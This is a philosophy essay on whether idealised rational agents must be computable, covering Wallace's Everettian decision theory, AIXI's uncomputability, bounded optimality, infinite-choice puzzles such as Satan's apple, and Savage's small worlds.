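If idealised agents must be computers, they can't always recognise exact ties in the ranking that Wallace's ordering axiom requires. But mistakes about ties and near-ties do them little harm, so a computer can still approximate the Born rule if it can estimate the weights and utilities.

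The best option can also be uncomputable even when the utility function is computable. Richter and Wong cite examples in which no bundle with computable quantities is the best one the consumer can afford. They prove that this cannot happen if the utility function is quasiconcave, a common assumption in economics which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

Lopez-Wild proves a similar result for lotteries with known chances. The theorem assumes von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and, roughly, that for each simple lottery a program can list the lotteries the agent strictly prefers to it and those she likes less. She then has a computable utility function, which a program can find from her preferences. So maximising expected utility does not in itself require an uncomputable agent. The halting bets are harder because nobody tells the agent the chances.

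Alain Lewis's *Recursive Rational Choice* (1981) reaches what looks like a much more pessimistic conclusion. Lewis started from a theorem that Gerald Kramer published in 1974 about finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Kramer proved that if there are infinitely many options, no two of them equally good, then no such machine can pick the best option from every finite menu. Lewis wanted a similar result for Turing machines. His theorem concerns an agent who chooses from computable sets of options, where the options approximate points in a bounded region of space, as bundles of goods do. If a computable function represents her preferences and the menus overlap in a certain way, then no computer can *realise* her choices.

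Lewis uses "realise" in an unusually strong sense, which requires an algorithm that can decide, for any suitable sequence of menus, exactly which pairs consist of a menu and the agent's choice from it. In his example, the menus are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the agent always picks the largest number. Lewis counts this as impossible to realise, although a pocket calculator could make the right choice from any of these menus that fits in its memory. He also warns against concluding that computable rational choice does not exist. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a computer cannot choose rationally in the ordinary sense. Lewis returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985).

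### Best replies to another program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play many times, cooperating can be the better choice, and the best strategy depends on how the opponent reacts. One might hope that if the opponent is a computer program, some other program is the best reply to it.

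In a repeated game where later payoffs count for less, a finite automaton has a best reply that another finite automaton can carry out. But as Zame and Nachbar (1996) point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, there may be no automaton that can *find* that reply, although a Turing machine can. They also show that if the players themselves are Turing machines, then in many of these games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no best reply that a program can carry out.

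A simplified game shows how a rational strategy can be one that no computer could follow. In round $n$ you name 0 or 1, and your opponent starts running program $n$, which may eventually print 0 or 1 or may run forever. If it prints the number you named, your opponent does you a favour in the next round. A best reply must therefore correctly predict the output of every program that prints 0 or 1. If a computer could do this, somebody could write a program that works out the computer's prediction of its own output and prints the other number, so the prediction would be wrong.

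A computer that knows the opponent's program can find a nearly perfect reply. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. All the rounds after the hundredth then carry about 0.003 per cent of the total weight together, so the computer can try every sequence of moves for the first hundred rounds and choose the best one. With two moves in each round there are about $10^{30}$ sequences, which is finite but far too many for any real computer to check. Requiring idealised agents to be computers therefore rules out perfect replies, but still allows nearly perfect ones that are impractical to find.

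### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal learner for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings. At each step it acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise its total expected reward, with later rewards discounted. To predict what will happen, it averages over an infinite list of environments, which includes every computable one:

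$$\xi(e\mid a)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e\mid a).$$

Here $\nu(e\mid a)$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the observations and rewards $e$ in response to the acts $a$. The weight $w_\nu$ is AIXI's initial confidence that it is in environment $\nu$, and is generally higher for environments with shorter programs.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no version of AIXI is computable. Suppose one were. Then a computable environment could simulate it and give a reward of 0 until the agent did something AIXI would not do, and a reward of 1 at every step after that. This environment would be on AIXI's list, with some weight $w$ above zero. As AIXI kept receiving no reward, the reward it expected from its present course would eventually fall below $w$. But this environment would have predicted every reward correctly, so its weight would still be at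 least $w$, and AIXI would expect at least $w$ from doing something else. AIXI would therefore choose an act other than the one it chooses, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter accept that a perfect agent may be uncomputable, but they require it to be *limit computable*. A program must be able to approach the correct answer by repeatedly revising its own, though nobody may know how long to wait. They argue that an ideal without this property would be useless for guiding practical research. AIXI as Hutter defined it fails this condition for two reasons.

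One reason is that two acts may have exactly the same value. Either would be fine for AIXI to choose, but a program that keeps revising its estimates might switch between them forever. This problem disappears if AIXI may choose any act within a small margin of the best. The program can then keep its current choice until another act looks clearly better, and the switching eventually stops. The margin can shrink towards zero over time.

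The other reason concerns environments that may end. Hutter's definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one act brings a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another brings a reward of 0.01, after which the world continues with no more rewards. An agent that follows Hutter's definition chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter instead use a definition that counts every reward the agent receives. They chose it mainly because it makes AIXI easier to approximate, but it also seems to be a better account of what the agent should want.

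| Agent, with no fixed end to its life | Exactly the best act | An act within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, counting only futures that last forever | For some choices of programming language, not limit computable | For some choices of programming language, not limit computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | Not computable, but limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
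| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

The programming language matters because it determines which environments have short programs. In the last row, a computable agent can come within any fixed margin of the best possible performance by ignoring rewards so distant that they hardly count. So AIXI is hard to approximate mainly because it must learn about every environment on its list. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another limit-computable agent that explores more. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means roughly that its average shortfall from the best possible performance eventually vanishes.

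Limit computability is a fairly weak condition, since even the perfect strategy for halting bets satisfies it. If AIXI has to act by noon, the program that approximates it will have an answer by then, but perhaps not a good one. The condition makes sense for an ideal that researchers use to design better agents, since they can give those agents more and more time. It is less suitable as an account of what an idealised agent could do, because actions usually have deadlines.

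### Learning which calculations to trust

Other theories start with a computer and describe what good reasoning would be for it on questions it cannot settle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. No efficient betting scheme can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount. Given a long series of programs that never halt, it learns to assign low probabilities to their halting within any computable time limit, even if it cannot prove that they will run forever.

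Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extend this approach to choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as bets on remote digits of π. It considers hypotheses that a computer can evaluate efficiently, each pairing a recommended option with a predicted reward. A rational agent must keep testing hypotheses whose predicted rewards are higher than it expects to get, and follow those whose recommended options bring the predicted reward. It must also not overestimate its own rewards in the long run.

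Suppose such an agent can have 0.6 for certain, or a bet that pays 1 if a certain remote digit of π is even and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know the digit and take the bet whenever it wins. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the bounded agent learns to value the bet at about 0.5 and takes the 0.6. This seems the right choice for someone who can't work out the digit, and a computer can follow the strategy in full. But the theory guarantees good choices only in the long run, and only if the agent finds out how its bets turned out. The agent can eventually calculate the digit of π, but if it bets on whether a program halts and the program never does, it can't learn the result by waiting.

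### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) deals with deadlines directly. They do not ask which act is best at each moment, but which program is best for a particular machine to run. If $P_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(p,M,E)$ is the expected utility of running program $p$ on it in the environments $E$, a bounded-optimal program is

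$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\in P_M}V(p,M,E).$$

The time a program takes to calculate affects its score, because the world changes while the machine is thinking.

Imagine that a machine has one second for each halting bet. Of the programs it will face, 30 per cent halt within a second, 5 per cent halt later and 65 per cent never halt. If the machine runs each program for the whole second and says "never" when time is up, it wins 95 per cent of its bets. It could instead run each program for half the second and spend the other half looking for patterns in the code that show it will halt. Suppose the machine then misses 2 per cent of the programs, which halt in the second half of the second, but recognises another 3 per cent that halt later. It wins 96 per cent, so this method is better, though a bounded-optimal program might do better still.

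A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. The machine can run that program by definition, so bounded optimality automatically satisfies the realisability requirement. But the machine and its designer may both be unable to work out which program is best. A machine could also run the best program by luck, just as Truelog's chip happened to give him true beliefs about logic. Bounded optimality is therefore still a standard rather than a procedure for finding good programs.

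Bounded optimality also depends on the choice of machine. Russell and Subramanian reduce this dependence with a weaker notion, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. A designer can then ignore a constant difference in speed, such as a tenfold one, but still has to assume some kind of machine.

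If an agent could use any program, with no limit on time or memory, there might be no best one. Any program it used for the halting bets would fail to win at least one. Somebody could then add a line with the right answer for that bet, and the new program would win every bet the old one won and one more.

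## What follows if no executable strategy meets the standard?

If there is no best program for the halting bets, nobody can meet the standard "run the best program". A sceptic might suspect that in some worlds, likewise, no strategy meets the standards that a rational agent must meet. Wallace raises this suspicion in his formal proof, just after defending diachronic consistency. His imagined sceptic objects that listing what rationality would require in such a universe doesn't show that it makes sense there, and that perhaps it doesn't.

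Wallace answers that his axioms only narrow down the set of rational strategies. Excluding every strategy would be a problem, but the Born rule satisfies all the axioms, and an agent can follow it. If he is right, the realisability requirement is harmless, because it rules out only rivals of the Born rule.

### Rational by default?

Wallace's answer should satisfy someone who fears that the axioms contradict one another. But the axioms are only necessary conditions for rationality, so he needs a further premise to conclude that following the Born rule is rational:

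1. At least one strategy is rational for an agent in an Everettian universe.
2. Every rational strategy satisfies the axioms.
3. Only the Born rule satisfies the axioms.
4. So the Born rule is rational.

*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* disputes the first step. If whatever played the role of probability changed unpredictably, a rational agent would have nothing to base decisions on, and a physical theory could have this consequence without contradiction. So we can't derive the Born rule by assuming that Everett's universe is suited to decision making. Perhaps probabilities in such a universe would have to be proportional to numbers of branches. If there are no such numbers, there may be no probabilities, rather than probabilities given by some other rule.

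Dizadji-Bahmani makes a similar point about branching indifference. He argues that it would not be rational by default even if it were the only strategy available. He also denies that it is the only one, because an agent could set her degrees of belief at whim, and they might then conflict with branching indifference. We would want a positive reason before calling setting them at whim rational, and he thinks branching indifference needs one too.

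Wallace can answer this, as he can Kent's similar complaint, by pointing to his arguments for the axioms. He could also defend the first step by arguing that people evidently do make rational decisions, so if Everett was right, some strategy must be rational in an Everettian universe. But this supports the first step only for someone who already accepts Everett's theory. A critic can reply that if nobody could choose rationally in an Everettian universe, and people do choose rationally, then Everett was wrong.

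The same critical paper gives a reason to doubt that agents who fail Wallace's standard would be unable to act. Its example is a universe in which the total weight of the branches can change over time, and at different rates in different branches. According to the paper, Wallace's assumptions imply that rational action is impossible there because weight is not conserved. Yet an agent who knew how much conscious experience each branch would contain could multiply that amount by how good the experience would be and try to maximise the total over time. If that is a sensible way to choose, rational action is possible in this universe and Wallace's standard is mistaken.

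### A universe with branches but no weights

Wallace himself describes a universe in which his principles leave no rational strategy. In his unpublished paper, Wallace defines a *minimal* branching universe as a tree of states in which branches split and never rejoin. The tree is the whole physical description, so the branches have no weights. An agent bets for tokens, such as large banknotes, that she can spend only at some later time. Wallace requires her to follow three principles:

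- **Dominance.** If two futures branch in the same way, but one of them contains an extra reward in some branch, she prefers that one.
- **Preparation indifference.** If two futures are physically identical from some moment before she can spend the tokens, she is indifferent between them.
- **Constancy.** If two futures both give a token to all of her successors, or both give a token to none, she is indifferent between them, however much they branch. This amounts to branching indifference.

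Wallace's erasure argument now applies to any two branches, since there are no weights to tell them apart. If the world splits into a branch where an atom decays and one where it doesn't, a bet on decay and a bet against it leave identical futures after erasure. Preparation indifference then requires the agent to be indifferent between the two bets, as if decay had a probability of 1/2. The same argument gives each branch of a three-way split a probability of 1/3.

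The contradiction comes from the two cases that already caused problems for dividing probability equally at each split. In the first case, a coin toss gives heads or tails, and a second toss splits only the heads branch, into HH and HT. Heads has a probability of 1/2, and Wallace says that the second toss cannot change this. In the second case, a single event produces HH, HT and T at once, so heads has a probability of 2/3. But after erasure, a bet on heads leaves the same result in both cases. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two bets, even though she has to assign them different probabilities.

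Giving up probabilities would not help her. In the three-way split, a bet on HT alone is as good as a bet on tails. A bet on heads also pays in HH, so by dominance it is better than a bet on tails. With two tosses, she has to be indifferent between heads and tails. But each bet has the same final result in both cases, so she must both prefer heads to tails and not prefer it. Wallace concludes that she has no rational strategy at all, "probabilistic or otherwise". He says that rational life would be impossible in such a universe if branching were at all frequent, though he does not think the universe itself is metaphysically impossible.

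A footnote mentions a possible escape. Someone in this universe might reject constancy, and Wallace leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show why this does not work. The exercise is harder than he suggests. Here are three ways to value a bet on heads:

| What the agent goes by | Two tosses | One three-way split | What she has to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability divided equally at each split | 1/2 | 2/3 | Preparation indifference |
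| The share of her final successors who win | 2/3 | 2/3 | The claim that the second toss cannot matter |
| The number of her final successors who win | 2 | 2 | Constancy |

The agent who decides by the number of winners prefers heads in both cases, and her preferences depend only on the final state. The second toss matters to her because it gives her another successor with a token. In a minimal universe the number of her successors is definite, so Wallace can't reply that it is undefined. To criticise her, he has to rely on the realisability requirement.

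The agent who judges bets by the *share* of winners satisfies all three principles as Wallace states them. She disagrees with him only about whether the second toss can change the value of a bet on the first. To exclude her, he needs something like diachronic consistency, as he does in quantum mechanics.

The realisability requirement is harmless in an Everettian universe only because the Born rule is available there and satisfies the other axioms. In a minimal universe, someone who accepts preparation indifference and diachronic consistency can still choose by the number of winners. But if branching is constant, the requirement excludes that strategy too, so no strategy remains.

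One could conclude, with Wallace, that nobody in such a universe can be rational. One could instead give up a principle. Wallace considers this response when he discusses universes with weights. The weights remove the contradiction, but none of the agent's successors cares what weight she has. If an agent should ignore whatever all her successors will ignore, she should ignore the weights too, and the contradiction returns. Wallace says a "robust response" would be to reject that principle, since we had better not accept one that makes our decisions incoherent. He does not settle on this response, but one could give it for a minimal universe too. The inhabitants would still have to decide which bets to take, and some choices would be better than others. For example, they should take a free token in one branch rather than no token in any.

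### EverBetter Wine

Wallace distinguishes widespread incoherence from the localised kind, which arises only in contrived situations and leaves a rule useful everywhere else. Decision theorists have found several contrived situations that involve infinitely many options but no branching. One comes from Pollock, who also questioned whether agents can infallibly do what they choose. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints his description. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, and the problem is to decide when to drink it.

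Suppose that drinking the wine on day $n$ is worth

$$V(n)=\frac{100\,n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 50 if its owner drinks it on the first day, 90 on the ninth and 99 on the ninety-ninth. If she will live forever and doesn't mind waiting, every day is worse than the next, so no day is best. If she waits whenever waiting another day would be better, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing.

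The owner can easily carry out any plan of the form "drink it on day $n$". More information, more computing power or even an oracle would not help her find the best day, because there isn't one. The halting bets are different because each program has a right answer, though an agent may be unable to find it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which postponement does more harm. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. When the day is over, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and so on. The man accepts every offer, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, and spends eternity in Hell. According to Arntzenius et al., he goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Their next example shows that this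 explanation does not work for every such case.

### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers to the story. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. If she takes the first $n$ pieces and no others, her total is

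$$\frac12+\frac14+\cdots+\frac1{2^n}=1-\frac1{2^n}.$$

If she takes all of them, she gets 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan advises her to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many of the other pieces, the first piece gives her more apple at no risk. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. Either way she should take it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all.

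If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument fails. It seems convincing because similar arguments work when there are finitely many options. Suppose your green trousers go better than any others with everything you might wear. If you have finitely many possible outfits, at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers. Eve has infinitely many possible selections and none is best, so she need not choose one that includes any particular piece. She can take the first ten, for example, and get about 0.999.

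Eve's choice is harder if Satan offers the pieces one after another. In Meacham's version, he offers the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that all the offers are over within two minutes. If Eve can bind herself in advance to stop after a million pieces, she is in the same position as when she chose all at once, with many good plans but no best one.

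Suppose that Eve cannot bind herself and is always certain that her present choice will not influence her later ones. She may plan to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers her the next one, taking it will still seem better than refusing it. She considers her later choices at every step, which the man in Purgatory failed to do, and takes every piece anyway. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that each of her choices is rational, although she loses the Garden by making them all. To make this more acceptable, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. The adviser for piece 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking it. In their view, Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

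The ability to bind oneself would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny independent chance of weakness at each step is ruinous. If Eve resolves to stop but has a fixed chance above zero of taking each later piece, even one in ten million, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. "Take ten pieces and stop" is therefore quite hard to approximate, since an agent who is almost perfectly steady ends up no better off than one who takes everything. To avoid this, Eve would need her chance of weakness to shrink quickly from one piece to the next, for instance by half each time.

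Sometimes a more modest ability is enough. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and happens to say "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start that made him more likely to say "1", he was irrational not to, but otherwise they think he did nothing irrational.

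Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding". It might give Eve an extra option, such as a button that makes all her later choices for her, or it might give her the willpower to stick to whatever plan she makes. Only the extra option helps an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because sticking to a plan to refuse the next piece would mean departing from the theory when Satan offers it.

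Meacham also rejects the excuse that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself. Earlier attempts to excuse decision theories blamed agents' lack of "mixed acts", which leave the choice to chance, and he argues that both excuses fail for similar reasons. A theory of choice is supposed to advise agents in the situations they are in, so telling Eve that she would have done well with a button is not much use if she doesn't have one.

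*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls the general problem a discontinuity at infinity, in which each choice in an infinite sequence seems right but the choice they lead to in the limit is much worse than the sequence suggests. It points out that an agent like Eve is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each attract her but together leave her worse off. Suppose Satan charges a quarter of what each piece of the apple is worth to her. She pays 1/4 for the whole apple and would then gladly pay another 8 to return it and stay in the Garden, which leaves her with no apple and a loss of 8.25. Money pumps normally work on people with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but Eve's preferences are not cyclic.

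### Is every choice irrational?

One response is to accept that these cases are dilemmas in which every choice is irrational. Whatever day the owner of the wine chooses, she could have chosen a better one. This response does not straightforwardly conflict with "ought implies can". If we criticise her for drinking the wine on day 7, we are criticising her for something she could have avoided by waiting until day 8. But she can't avoid all such criticism, because she would have to choose a day that no other day beats, and there isn't one.

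The realisability requirement does not rule out dilemmas either, since rationality can have a necessary condition even if no strategy is rational. The guidance argument counts more heavily against them. If every choice is irrational, calling one irrational gives the owner no reason to prefer another, and does not distinguish drinking the wine at once from waiting a thousand days.

A second response is to let her settle for an option that is good enough. Meacham adopts this rule for cases with no best act. If there is a lowest level of utility that no act can exceed, an agent may choose any act within some small margin of it. If there is no such level, she may choose any act above some very high threshold. With a margin of 0.001, Eve may stop after ten pieces, since she then falls short of 1 by 1/1024.

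With the same margin, the owner of the wine would have to wait 99,999 days, or about 274 years. If we measured the wine's value from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, she could drink it after 999 days. Decision theory does not fix the unit of utility, so a margin of 0.001 has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a unit. Setting the margin as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best prospects would help, but this is impossible if utility has no upper limit. For example, an agent may be able to receive any finite number of dollars she names, and may value each dollar as much as the last. She must then have some threshold, and any threshold is arbitrary.

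The usual reasons for settling do not apply here. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer because working out the best time to sell would take time and effort. Eve already knows that eleven pieces are better than ten, and she loses nothing by taking another. Her only reason to settle is that she has to stop somewhere.

The remaining response is to weaken the standard. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that when there is no best option, we should stop asking which choice is rational and merely rank the choices. On this view, if God lets people choose how long to live, someone who asks for two years does better than someone who asks for one, and that ranking is all we can say about their choices. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses weakening as one response to different puzzles, about agents with limited time and memory. He also reviews a strategy he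 calls "the way of indirection", in which the rationality of an act depends on the rationality of the deliberation behind it. On that approach, Eve's choice of ten pieces could be rational because she reached it sensibly, even though eleven would have been better.

A ranking fits these cases best, because it keeps everything decision theory can justify and adds no arbitrary threshold. It gives Eve no stopping point, but any stopping point would be an arbitrary number. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to the proverbial ass between two equally attractive bales of hay, which will go to one rather than starve. Her position is odder than the ass's, though, because she has to pick an option she knows is worse than others.

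The response works less well in a minimal branching universe, where the principles contradict one another about whether a bet on heads is better than a bet on tails, rather than giving an endless series of better and better strategies. The agent has no ranking to use until they give up one of the principles.

### Too much idealisation

Idealising an agent too far can also leave her unable to choose. In *Why the angels cannot choose*, Alexander (2012) shows that arguably natural constraints on an idealised agent's preferences force her to be indifferent among entire families of goods, and concludes that she cannot choose among them. She could presumably still pick one at random, as the ass does, but her preferences would not explain why she picked it. Alexander suggests that his result limits how far we can idealise agents before the idea of choice starts to lose its meaning.

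EverBetter Wine also depends on idealisation, because the owner has to be immortal and certain that nothing will happen to the bottle. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance each day that one of them won't survive until the next. Waiting from day $n$ to day $n+1$ is then worthwhile only if

$$0.98\times V(n+1)>V(n),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n(n+2)<49.$$

This is true up to day 6 and false from day 7 on, so she should drink the wine on day 7. The more limited agent has a best choice, which the ideal agent lacked. In a minimal branching universe, however, a limited agent is worse off than an ideal one, because she could not count her successors even if she decided to care about them.

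## How can anyone choose when the consequences cannot all be tracked?

The owner of the EverBetter Wine could choose a day once she faced a daily risk, because waiting was then no longer worthwhile. Wallace's small-world objection is that an agent who cares about branching never reaches such a point. Wallace argues that people can assess an act only if they can identify, at least roughly, a time when its outcome is settled. Someone who wins a bet can ask what the money is worth to her once she has it. But if she also wants as many successors as possible, getting the money doesn't settle the bet's value, because her successors go on branching. To value the bet now, she would have to work out how much branching it will lead to over the whole lifetime of the universe.

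Even an agent who could track every microscopic event, which the epistemic objection says nobody can do, would face this problem. Suppose one act gives her three times as many successors today as another, but the second act's successors multiply one per cent faster each year. The second act overtakes the first after about 110 years, and a later difference in growth could put the first ahead again.

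She could avoid this by caring only about how many successors she has at noon tomorrow. Her sum would then have an end, but noon tomorrow is an arbitrary deadline. If she instead always looks one day ahead, her successors will use later deadlines than she does and may come into conflict with her.

Ordinary acts also have effects that never stop, and decision theorists had to deal with this problem long before anyone worried about branches. Wallace cites Savage on this point.

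### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant. Taken literally, this means that a person has only one decision to make, how to live, and could in principle make it once and for all. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage admitting that this is highly unrealistic and that he discusses the "grand decision" with "tongue in cheek". In practice, people divide their lives into smaller problems. Savage called a simplified problem a small world, and the imaginary problem that includes every distinction the grand world.

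Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. As *Making decisions in large worlds* explains, an agent is in a small world if she can always look before she leaps, and in a large one if there are bridges she cannot cross before she comes to them. Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds.

One of Savage's small worlds concerns a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The utilities here are made up:

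| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette: 0 |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash: 6 |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and a wasted egg: 7 | Five-egg omelette: 7 |

If the chance of a rotten egg is 10 per cent, using the bowl is worth 9, using the saucer 8.7 and throwing the egg away 7, so the cook should use the bowl.

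In the grand world, though, "six-egg omelette" is not a final result. Its value depends on further facts, such as who eats it, so Savage treated it as a gamble on those facts. A small world represents the grand world properly if the utility of each small-world outcome equals the expected utility of the gamble it stands for, and if each small-world event has the same probability as in the grand world. Savage called a small world that meets both conditions a real microcosm, and one that fails a pseudo-microcosm.

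The probabilities can go wrong because Savage derives them from preferences. Suppose rain has a probability of 1/2, and a taxi voucher is worth 10 to a woman if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. A bet that gives her the voucher if it rains is then worth 5, and one that gives it to her if it doesn't is worth 2.5. If we treat the voucher as a prize of fixed value, she seems to think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, which would give rain a probability of 2/3. Preferring the first bet is sensible, but if she used 2/3 to bet money, she would pay \$60 for a ticket worth \$100 if it rains, when its expected payoff is \$50.

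### When more detail changes the choice

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, adds a detail to the omelette: the cook's guest can taste whether the eggs are fresh. Suppose the first five eggs are equally fresh, the sixth is as fresh as they are if it is good, and an omelette made entirely of fresh eggs is worth 20 more than an ordinary one. There is an even chance that the five eggs are fresh, whether or not the sixth is rotten. On average, a six-egg omelette is now worth 20 and a five-egg one 17. The two best acts are worth

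$$\text{bowl: }0.9\times20=18,\qquad \text{saucer: }0.9\times19+0.1\times16=18.7 .$$

The cook should now use the saucer, because a rotten egg might ruin something much better than an ordinary omelette.

Adding another fact can reverse the choice again. Suppose the sixth egg is rotten only when the other five are stale, perhaps because they came from the same box. The overall chances of freshness and of a rotten egg don't change, but a rotten egg can now ruin only an ordinary omelette. The bowl is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 19, while the saucer is still worth 18.7.

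The cook doesn't need the longer table to get this right. The philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), formulates expected utility so that it does not matter how finely one divides the outcomes. If a coarse outcome $o$ covers the finer outcomes $o_1,o_2,\ldots$, its utility under act $A$ should be

$$U_A(o)=\sum_i P_A(o_i\mid o)\,U(o_i).$$

This is the average value of the finer outcomes, given that $A$ leads to $o$. When the eggs come from the same box, the average must be different for each column of the table. If the cook makes a five-egg omelette after finding a rotten egg, it is certainly an ordinary one, so it is worth 7, not 17. With the right averages, the short table and the long one always give the same results.

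This does not hold for every theory of choice. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak lets a cautious agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by counting a chance of $p$ as only $p^2$. Suppose one outcome is really an even chance of 10 or 0. She values it at ¼ × 10 = 2.5. If a ticket gives her an even chance of this outcome or a sure 10, she values the ticket at 2.5 + ¼ × 7.5 = 4.375, and would rather have a sure 5. But the ticket is also a three-quarters chance of 10, which she values at 9/16 × 10 = 5.625, so whether she should prefer it to a sure 5 depends on how she describes it.

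Almost every outcome involves a further gamble. Even a prize of a million dollars may turn out well or badly. An agent like this could therefore need a description of the grand world to know what her own rule recommends. The realisability requirement is then a real objection to such a rule, unless the agent may use whichever description she has.

Expected utility theory requires less of her, but she still has to estimate the averages, and she cannot check them because nobody has a complete description to check them against. Savage, whom Modica quotes, found that nobody could verify his solution "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Shafer concludes that people construct small worlds instead of extracting them from a grand one. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy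 may be good or bad, and sometimes another argument is better.

Giving up probabilities would not remove the difficulty. A theory based on narratives faces it too, because a narrative also leaves most things out. Greco (2023) argues in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* that psychologists who defend such a theory apply a double standard when they criticise probabilistic theories for failing in grand worlds but praise their own for how it handles small ones.

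The agent who wants more successors can use averages too, which weakens the small-world objection. Suppose one act gives her $N_A$ successors today and another gives her $N_B$, and later branching will multiply either number by an unknown factor. If the factor has the same finite average $G$ after both acts, she expects $N_A G$ successors from the first act and $N_B G$ from the second. She can compare the acts without knowing $G$ or adding up all the branching in the history of the universe, but she needs some reason to think that the average is the same after both acts.

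### Effects nobody can foresee

A similar question arises for anyone who cares about the consequences of ordinary acts. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that we have no idea what most of those consequences are. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), his argument is that acts that affect who will exist have "massive and inscrutable causal ramification". Many important acts affect this directly, and a great many trivial ones do so indirectly, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of their total consequences.

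In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both of them reach each later point on their way home, which delays or hurries other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child it is. Everything that child does, and the lives of all its descendants, will then be consequences of the decision to help.

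Greaves points out that the number of people affected grows with each generation, whereas some philosophers have hoped that such effects die away. Nor can we expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose the help is worth 1 and has 10,000 later effects, each of which is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, independently of the others. The later effects will typically add up to about 80 in one direction or the other, and to exactly zero less than one per cent of the time. In almost half of cases, they will be bad enough to make helping the worse choice.

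So nobody can follow the rule "do whatever will actually have the best consequences", any more than the trader can buy only shares that will rise. But Greaves argues that expected value still favours helping. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the values of two possible futures. Helping might lead to the first and walking on to the second, or it might be the other way round. If the agent has no reason to think one of these more likely than the other, they contribute

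$$\tfrac12(v_1-v_2)+\tfrac12(v_2-v_1)=0$$

to the difference in expected value between the acts. The actual effects do not cancel, but the agent's reasons for expecting them do.

This argument relies on a principle of indifference, on which we should give equal probability to possibilities when our evidence is symmetrical between them. Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects that principle because the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If you know only that someone will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf, you might give "red" a probability of 1/2, since the cover will be red or not red, or 1/10 if you list ten colours. Branch counting has much the same problem, because its results depend on how we divide up the cells.

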